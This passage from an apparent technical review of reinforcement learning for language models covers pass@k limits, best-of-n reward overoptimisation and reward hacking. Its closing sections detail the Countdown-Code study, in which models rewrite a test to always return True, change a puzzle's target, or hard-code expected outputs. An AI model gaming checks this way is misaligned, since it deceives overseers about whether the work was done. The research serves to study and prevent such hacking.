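The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the counts were 23 before training and 20 after, and only one of those 20 had not been solved before training.

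At large k, a model has many chances to guess an AIME answer, which is just an integer below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems. The sample is tiny, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

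More exploration slightly raised the trained model's pass@k at large k, but the starting model still scored higher. This was true both of training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of eight and of sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, chosen so that its entropy matched the starting model's. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions raised its pass@k well above its starting model's at every k.

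### What a finite sample can show

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model bounds what the trained model can do in a realistic number of attempts. They acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, so the boundary depends on how many the evaluator allows. No experiment could establish an absolute boundary. A softmax policy gives every permitted response some probability, so any solution that training finds was already possible, and no number of failures proves that a probability is zero.

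Training allows far fewer attempts per problem than these evaluations do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem that a policy solves 5% of the time. There is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail, but with 256 attempts the policy is almost certain to solve the problem at least once.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which it produces at least one verified success within a stated number of samples. Comparing the sets from before and after training shows which questions the model solved both times, only before, only after, or neither time. The researchers drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per maths question for most models, and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks.

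| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model tested. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one set of samples and not in the next. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 36 against 163. A "never solved" question with no successes in 8,192 samples could still have a success rate of up to 0.037%, at 95% confidence. Checking more answers also gives a verifier more chances to accept a wrong one, so a few questions may count as solved when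 they were not.

The totals don't show the very large improvements on some puzzles. In one, the model must colour a graph with 20 vertices so that linked vertices have different colours. The first ProRL model solved 88% of these puzzles at the first attempt. Its starting model solved practically none in four attempts and needed 4,096 to reach 90%. For anyone limited to a few attempts, the trained model has a new ability, even if training only made existing solutions more frequent. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the trained model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% solved against the starting model's 35%.

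Losses can be just as hard to see at small k. In a leg-counting task, the same model solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts per question, it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

### Whether longer training widens the range

The ProRL models come from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, which argued that earlier studies had stopped training before new abilities could develop. Training combined GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model so that the policy could keep changing. The counts above partly support this argument. The second model gained 48 questions, more than any other model of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in the comparison, but it also lost the most.

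Of those 48 questions, 39 were outside maths, which agrees with an explanation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model had seen little of the task in pre-training and the training problems were at the edge of its competence, neither already easy nor far out of reach. Maths benchmarks tend not to meet the first condition because pre-training covers maths heavily, so studies that use them will find less expansion than studies that use unfamiliar puzzles.

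Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that both sides are right about different stages of training. They start from the softmax gradient described earlier, in which an option's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

Suppose a policy uses a familiar method 50% of the time, a useless one 49% and an excellent one 1%, and the methods earn average rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1, respectively. The policy's average reward is 0.41. Leaving out the step size, the familiar method's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195, while the excellent one's rises by only 0.01 × 0.59 ≈ 0.006, so at first the policy learns to rely on the familiar method.

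Once the useless method has disappeared, the familiar method may have 99% of the probability and the excellent one still 1%. The average reward is now 0.802, slightly more than the familiar method earns, so the familiar method's logit falls by 0.002 and the excellent method's rises by the same amount. The policy has begun to spread its probability more evenly, but about 100 times more slowly than it first narrowed, and only 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain the excellent method.

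This second stage requires the rare method to score higher than the common one. If both always pass, their advantages are zero and the reward favours neither. A hack that always passes meets this condition when honest attempts sometimes fail, just as a better proof does.

Several real runs went through the stages in the opposite order. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly from pre-training, using 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1.0. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model began solving new problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps, two of six benchmarks showed a small net gain partway through, but both ended below their starting level. On a set of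 olympiad problems, the number that the trained model solved and the starting model had not fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number that only the starting model had solved rose from 22 to 61.

In the two-stage account, 300 steps may be too few for the second stage, expansion, to begin. The same explanation could be given for any run that narrows, so the account needs a prediction of when expansion should start.

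### How solutions disappear at their first step

A policy can lose most of its ways of solving a problem and still solve it, and pass@k doesn't measure this loss because it counts only solved problems. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured it in Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers, each used once, to reach a target. A computer can list every solution. For example, the solutions for making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5, 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 and 5 − 9 + 4 × 7. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operator, so the first two share the opening "4 ×" and the third opens with "5 −". The probability of solving a problem through a given opening is the probability of starting that way times the probability of finishing correctly from there.

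The 3-billion-parameter model was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline. The last column gives the share of all valid solutions that the policy found in 320 samples per problem.

| PPO step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

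The policy's range of solutions grew at first, as Tang and colleagues found for their model, but then shrank. Part of the early growth came from better formatting, since fewer than 3% of the starting model's outputs had a valid format. The later decline is harder to dismiss because it appeared even on 58 problems that the policy solved at both step 50 and step 275, where the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%.

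To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions built by a solver and measured each token's probability at steps 25 and 275. The average log-probability fell by 4.50 nats (natural-log units) per token up to the first operator, and by 0.28 in the rest of the solution. A typical opening token therefore became about 90 times less likely, and a typical later token only 1.3 times less likely. In a separate model trained with GRPO, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

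The policy could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started. At step 275, it completed a solution through a chosen opening (the first number and operator) 1.8% of the time without help and 21.2% of the time when the prompt supplied the opening. With the same help at step 50, it had succeeded 11.3% of the time, so training had made the policy better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. In 320 unaided samples at step 275, the policy never used 28 of the openings it had used at step 50, but when the prompt supplied them, it completed them 53% of the time.

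This pattern is to be expected when a policy can be rewarded only for what it samples. If an opening does slightly worse than average early on, the policy samples it less often and has fewer chances to learn that it works. By the time the policy is good enough at arithmetic to finish such solutions, it no longer produces the openings that would earn the reward.

A higher temperature recovers only a few of the lost solutions. Sampling at 1.0 instead of 0.7 raised the share of valid solutions found by 1.6 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.4 points. As the earlier coding example showed, a fixed temperature adds little exploration once the distribution has collapsed. Asking the model for a different method had no clear effect. Moving some of the network's later layers partway back to their step-50 weights worked better, raising the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

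The opening matters more in Countdown than in ordinary maths problems, because only six to ten tokens of calculation follow it. In ordinary problems hundreds follow, and much more can go wrong. Zhou and Li compared models on six maths benchmarks before and after training, and found that the entropy of the first calculation still fell, by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@64 hardly changed, so the trained models began in less varied ways but solved about as many problems within 64 attempts.

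Other kinds of training preserve more variety. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on several written solutions per Countdown problem found 70.9% of all valid solutions, while the model trained with GRPO found 26.8%. The fine-tuned model had a lower pass@1, however, at 33.3% compared with 42.9% for the GRPO model.

### When correct steps earn more reward

A policy may sample a correct solution regularly and still learn something else. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this in a simplified model of reasoning. At each step the policy picks one operation from a fixed set, and the verifier checks only the final answer. For each operation they define the task-advantage ratio:

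ρ = P(success | the policy picks it at this step) / P(success | the policy picks something else)

They prove that the expected update to the operation's logit has the same sign as 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore favours an operation, correct or not, if picking it makes success more likely given how the policy currently handles the other steps.

The main theorem assumes that the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and that every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. The policy then learns the whole chain in a number of updates that grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. The bound also depends on p₀, the lowest starting probability of any correct operation. When p₀ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of updates.

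The advantage α can be far too small to use. In a parity problem, the policy must work out which of d bits, each +1 or −1, to multiply. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so a mostly correct selection does no better than guessing. If the policy starts by choosing bits at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 bits.

Reward can also push a policy toward a worse answer. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" only after prompt 1. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability p at each position. Averaged over the two prompts, an answer whose first digit is 1 succeeds with probability p, and one whose first digit is 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. A first digit of 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. Barzilai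 and colleagues prove that, with large batches, a policy whose initial p is above 1/3 learns to write "1, 1", which is always right, while one whose initial p is below 1/3 ends up always writing "2, 2", which is right half the time.

At p = 0.3, the policy writes the perfect answer in 9% of its rollouts and earns reward for it every time, yet training eliminates that answer. A policy must sample a good behaviour for reward to teach it, but sampling it isn't enough. We can't use the theory to determine whether reinforcement learning creates new skills, because in the theory the operations are fixed and training only changes how often the policy picks each one.

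### Problems with no successes at the start

If every rollout fails, reward provides no direction for improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a run where the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The same limit would apply if a model deliberately withheld a behaviour, because reward can't strengthen what the model never samples.

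Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model on a puzzle it never solves. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must find the one that ends at a named destination. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved the version with ten paths of ten points each. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a variant of GRPO, two methods that give credit for intermediate steps, and one that rewards a group of sampled answers if at least one is correct. None of the four raised the model's success rate above zero.

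The methods that credit individual steps failed because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, which is always zero if no continuation succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the chance of success with a stronger model that could solve the puzzle. About half the steps received some credit, but the policy still didn't learn the task and often degenerated into repeating characters.

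When half the training set consisted of easier puzzles, with five paths of five points, the policy learned to solve the hard version too, with no change to the algorithm. Reward on one prompt can thus make a behaviour more likely on another where the policy has never shown it, because the policy uses the same parameters for both. But the easier puzzles had to require the same procedure as the hard ones. Puzzles with only two paths didn't help, because the policy learned to try two and stop. Puzzles with paths of only two points didn't help either, because it learned to look up a single link.

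Partial credit is another way to get a first signal. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses programming tasks on which no rollout passed every test, so rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed got training started, although fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about the first 450 steps. That reward soon stopped helping on its own, so the recipe switches to rewarding only complete solutions. Partial credit changes which samples earn reward, and it would also reward a program that hard-codes the answers to a few tests.

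A teacher can also supply the missing solutions directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 256 times to find those that a model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to ten rarely solved and ten unsolved problems, then trained it with GRPO. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's examples made up a very small part of the training, but they gave the policy solutions to imitate that it had rarely or never sampled.

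## Drawing more samples against a learned reward model

Pass@k requires a check that can recognise a correct answer among the k attempts. No such check exists for summaries or advice, so developers often score these with a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Best-of-n selection draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Raising n increases search against the reward model without changing the policy's parameters, which separates the effect of sampling from the effect of updates.

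Suppose a policy has a 0.1% probability of sampling a flawed response that the reward model ranks first, and the same probability of sampling the response people would like best, which the reward model ranks second. Best-of-n returns the flawed response whenever the n samples include it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. It returns the response people would like best only if the samples include that response and not the flawed one, which happens with probability 0.999^n − 0.998^n.

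| Samples (n) | Returns the flawed response | Returns the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 6% | 6% |
| 256 | 23% | 18% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 23% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 2% |

With the same policy and reward model throughout, drawing more samples raises the chance of getting the best response to a peak of 25% near n = 700, then lowers it.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. If it overrates the flawed response by one point and scores everything else perfectly, its root-mean-square error on the policy's responses is only 0.03. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to that error times √n.

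### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the amount of selection by the KL divergence between what best-of-n returns and what the policy produces. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses. The average of log u for the highest of n samples is −1/n, so

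KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024.

The derivation treats u as continuous, with no repeated responses and no tied scores. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound for a language model, which has a finite set of responses. If no response has a probability above δ and no two scores tie, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is usually negligible for answers of a thousand tokens but can be large for short ones. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the example above, the divergence levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9, once best-of-n almost always returns the flawed response.

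### The 2022 experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring the decline would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

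Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising, which is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both methods, a sets the early gain and b the strength of the decline, but their values differ between the two. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses all its gain at twice that distance. Reaching that point takes many samples because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A curve that peaked at n = 64 would return to its starting level at about n = 890,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

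Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined less. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are far too long.

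Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score, so the researchers warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

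Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with that logarithm, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples. The square-root form is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

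### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define a hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

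Raising n increases the density n·u^(n−1) only where u is above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of responses by proxy score. An extra sample shifts probability towards the top 1.6% at n = 64 and towards the top 0.1% at n = 1,024. The threshold is the n at which the true reward gained in that top fraction no longer exceeds the true reward lost elsewhere. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

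Their method, HedgeTune, estimates the turning point from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It can tune n, or it can tune λ in a gentler rule called soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.0 is only 2.7 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.9. As n grows with λ fixed, the result approaches the KL-penalised optimum described earlier, with λ in place of 1/β. A rare flawed response therefore no longer wins just because there are enough samples to include it.

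In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where the relationship was reversed. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second test, the researchers trained small proxies on a larger reward model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where hacking occurred, a tuned λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The method needs true scores for calibration, so it can't correct a proxy error that those scores share.

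When answers are simply right or wrong, the spread of the scores can determine whether a threshold exists. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and eventually falls to zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at about

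n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

A small change in the spread can greatly affect the threshold n*. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 23 if they differ by 0.4.

Yano and colleagues checked this against 2,878 pairings of a problem and a model, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Their stopping rule needs no correct answers for calibration. It splits the scores seen so far into a high group and a low group. If the low group varies more, the rule stops sampling once there are at least 32 samples and the estimated n* has passed. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where hacking occurred and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more samples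 were still helping.

### Adjusting the reference model's temperature

Another remedy gives the policy's own probabilities more say in the selection. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, start from the KL-penalised optimum and add an exponent α to the reference model π₀:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp(w·r(y))

Here r is the proxy reward and w is its weight. The exponent α acts as an inverse temperature, so α = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, but it applies to the whole response rather than to each token separately. An α above 1 favours responses that are likely under the reference model, α = 0 removes the effect of the reference model's probabilities, and a negative α favours unlikely responses.

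In the earlier example, an honest answer has a probability of 20% and a hack has a probability of 0.1%. If the hack scores 0.5 higher, then with w = 10 and α = 1, the honest answer is only 1.3 times as likely as the hack. This ratio rises to 19 at α = 1.5 and to 270 at α = 2. Raising α would suppress a correct answer just as strongly if it had the same probability and score as the hack.

Nobody can compute this distribution over all possible responses, so the method approximates it in three steps:

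1. Draw n candidates from the reference model at its normal temperature.
2. Give each candidate the weight exp[(α − 1)·log π₀(y) + w·r(y)]. The exponent is α − 1 because the draw has already favoured each candidate in proportion to π₀.
3. Pick one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, or take the one with the highest weight.

Wang and colleagues tune α and w by gradient ascent to maximise the expected true reward on 200 questions with known answers, then keep both fixed.

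Their first test used multiple-choice science questions with images, which have few enough answers to compute the distribution exactly. The reference model was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled an answer and 66.1% when it took its most likely one. The test paired this model with an artificial proxy reward of adjustable accuracy. The calibrated combination was generally more accurate than either the proxy or the reference model alone. Calibration set α near zero for a very accurate proxy and relied more on the reference model for a mediocre one. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, because the answer it scored highest was then more likely to be wrong than a random choice.

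With α fixed at 1 and no negative weights, the method is essentially HedgeTune. When the proxy is useless, that version can only revert to ordinary sampling, which scores 63.4%, while the version with an adjustable α can reach 66.1% by choosing the most likely answer. This 2.7-point advantage comes entirely from low-temperature sampling.

The second test used school maths problems and extended the formula to several models. A small model generated up to 200 candidate solutions, then it and three other models scored them by average log-probability per token. Calibration set the weight of each model's score. The table shows the percentage accuracies that Wang and colleagues averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates.

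| Model writing the solutions | One sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Calibrated, random pick | Calibrated, highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Taking the highest weight beat the strongest baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker writers, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. Much of the gain probably comes from better judges rather than temperature. When Gemma wrote the solutions, calibration gave Phi's score a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own score almost zero. When Qwen2 wrote them, its own score got a negative weight, so calibration favoured solutions to which Qwen2 assigned lower probability. Neither test used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the results are limited evidence of how well the adjustment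 would work against the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### From selection to training

Best-of-n sampling can reveal a reward model's errors before training begins. If the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses sampled from the starting policy is flawed, training might reinforce that response.

But training repeats the selection on a policy that has already changed. Suppose each round trained the policy to match the output of best-of-4. Applying best-of-4 to the output of best-of-4 is the same as best-of-16, so after five rounds the policy would match best-of-1,024 from the starting policy. The probability of the flawed response would rise from 0.1% to 64%, even though each selection compared only four responses.

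Real training updates don't follow this schedule. GRPO raises the probability of every response that scores above its group's average, and shared parameters can spread a hack from one prompt to others. Training can also teach a policy skills that make new hacks possible, and no selection from the starting policy would reveal those hacks. A safe n therefore doesn't translate into a safe number of training steps, and KL divergence can't be used to convert between them because selection and training use it so differently. Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling when they reweighted a fixed set of responses to imitate KL-penalised training, but they leave training an actual policy to future work.

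## Test tampering in Countdown-Code, with and without earlier examples of it

Reward can strengthen a hack only after the policy has sampled it, so the source of the first samples matters. A policy may find a hack by chance during reinforcement learning, or it may have learned one in an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares these two routes on one task.

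The task is Countdown, the arithmetic game from Zhou and Li's experiments, set up as a small software project. The prompt contains two Python files. One, solution.py, holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for an expression. The other, test.py, holds a function that checks whether the expression uses each number once and reaches the target. The model returns edited versions of both files and, according to the prompt, earns reward only if the test passes and the format is right.

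The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. Training never uses the true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A response counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so a short program can count hacks exactly.

In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. An honest answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. A model that can't find one can change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to always return True.

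### Reinforcement learning alone

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt to train eight open Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

The six models may still have sampled hacks. Each run drew well over 100,000 rollouts, so a model that tampered once in 10,000 responses would have done it ten times or more, too rarely to show up on a plot of the hacking rate. A few hacks may not be enough to teach a model to hack, since honest successes in the same group shrink a lone hack's advantage, from +2.65 with no honest successes to +0.77 with four. In both models that did learn to hack, hacking rose sharply as the true reward levelled off. This fits the arithmetic, since a hack's advantage is largest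 on the puzzles the policy still can't solve.

### Adding a few cheating examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and fine-tuned on the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks that nobody had asked for. When o4-mini failed to find an expression, it sometimes rewrote the test instead, and these solutions passed the filter because it used the rewritten test.

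The hacking rate was still near zero after fine-tuning, but several models that had previously not learned to hack now did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate reached 80–90% during training and 96% in the final evaluation, and Qwen3-8B's results were similar. Their true reward fell as hacking rose, so hacking was replacing correct solutions they had been able to find.

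A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the hacking. With those examples removed and everything else unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

If a fine-tuned policy cheated at exactly its teacher's 1.2% rate, about one in 11 groups of eight rollouts would contain a hack. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, one group in 1,250 would. The policy probably also learned when to cheat. The teacher cheated when it was stuck, and a hack competes with the fewest honest solutions on puzzles where the policy is stuck.

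Even so, test tampering stayed low in some models, near zero throughout in Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training or later training may be why, but they did not test this.

Countdown-Code also tested ways to stop the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack kept the hacking rate below 20% while the true reward kept rising. A strict warning in the prompt also suppressed hacking, but the true reward collapsed to zero. The penalty probably worked because the model could already solve some problems honestly. If a group contains one hack and seven failures, GRPO cancels the penalty when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a hack worth 0.25 gets the same advantage (+2.65) as one worth 1. If one of the failures is replaced by an honest solution,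 the largest penalty cuts the hack's advantage from +1.73 to +0.28.

### How many examples it takes

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the small models had resisted hacking because they saw too few examples of it. They built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The table gives the approximate hacking rates that three models settled at during reinforcement learning.

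| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly at the 5% dose. Llama-3.2-3B reached the same final level of hacking at every dose, so for this model the examples affected only how soon it got there.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that hacking depends on the share of hacks in the data, not their number. The experiment can't quite establish this, because the dataset's size was fixed and so the share and the number rose together. A comparison with the larger dataset gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time when fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions that included about 190 hacks, but reached 80% when fine-tuned on 2,000 that included 100. Fewer hacks led to more hacking when they made up a larger share of the data, although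 the two runs also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

The honest examples may even make a model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% when it was first trained on 1,900 honest solutions and 100 hacks. One figure comes from a final evaluation and the other from the training curve, but the gap is large. Examples from a teacher make both the hack and the honest method more common, and the net effect depends on which increases more. Experiments on AI judges, described later, also introduce a hack in controlled amounts.

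### Which hack the policy learns

Khalifa and colleagues classified the hacks of two trained models and sampled each at two temperatures.

| Model | Evaluation temperature | Hacking rate | Hacks that rewrite the test | Hacks that change the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, examples then RL | 0 | 96.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, examples then RL | 1 | 85.0% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
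| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL alone | 0 | 60.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL alone | 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 100% |

Both hacks earn full reward, yet each model used one of them almost exclusively. The 7-billion-parameter model disabled the test, as o4-mini had done in the examples. The 3-billion-parameter model had no examples, and its hack was much closer to an honest attempt. On the puzzle with target 57, it tried a few sums, got 175, suggested that the puzzle might contain an error, and wrote 175 as the target. This changed one number in a file it had to edit anyway, whereas disabling the test means rewriting a function it could have copied. The models differ in size as well as in training, and the breakdown leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the larger model that learned to hack without examples.

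GRPO similarly settled on one option in Peng and colleagues' toy problem. Examples make the policy sample a hack more often, and they also make one particular hack initially more likely than the others.

At temperature 1, the larger model still changed the target in 0.04% of its hacks, or about 1 response in 3,000. If its developers locked test.py and continued training, the policy would already be sampling another hack.

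Reinforcement learning on Countdown also raised the rate of a hack it had never rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used a judge model to find which of the solutions that passed a few visible tests merely hard-coded the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing solutions that did so rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions and rose to 17% only with reinforcement learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists Countdown-Code among the reports that reinforcement learning amplifies hacks, whereas another report found only that models inherit them. A later section discusses this dispute.

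### What the two temperatures measure

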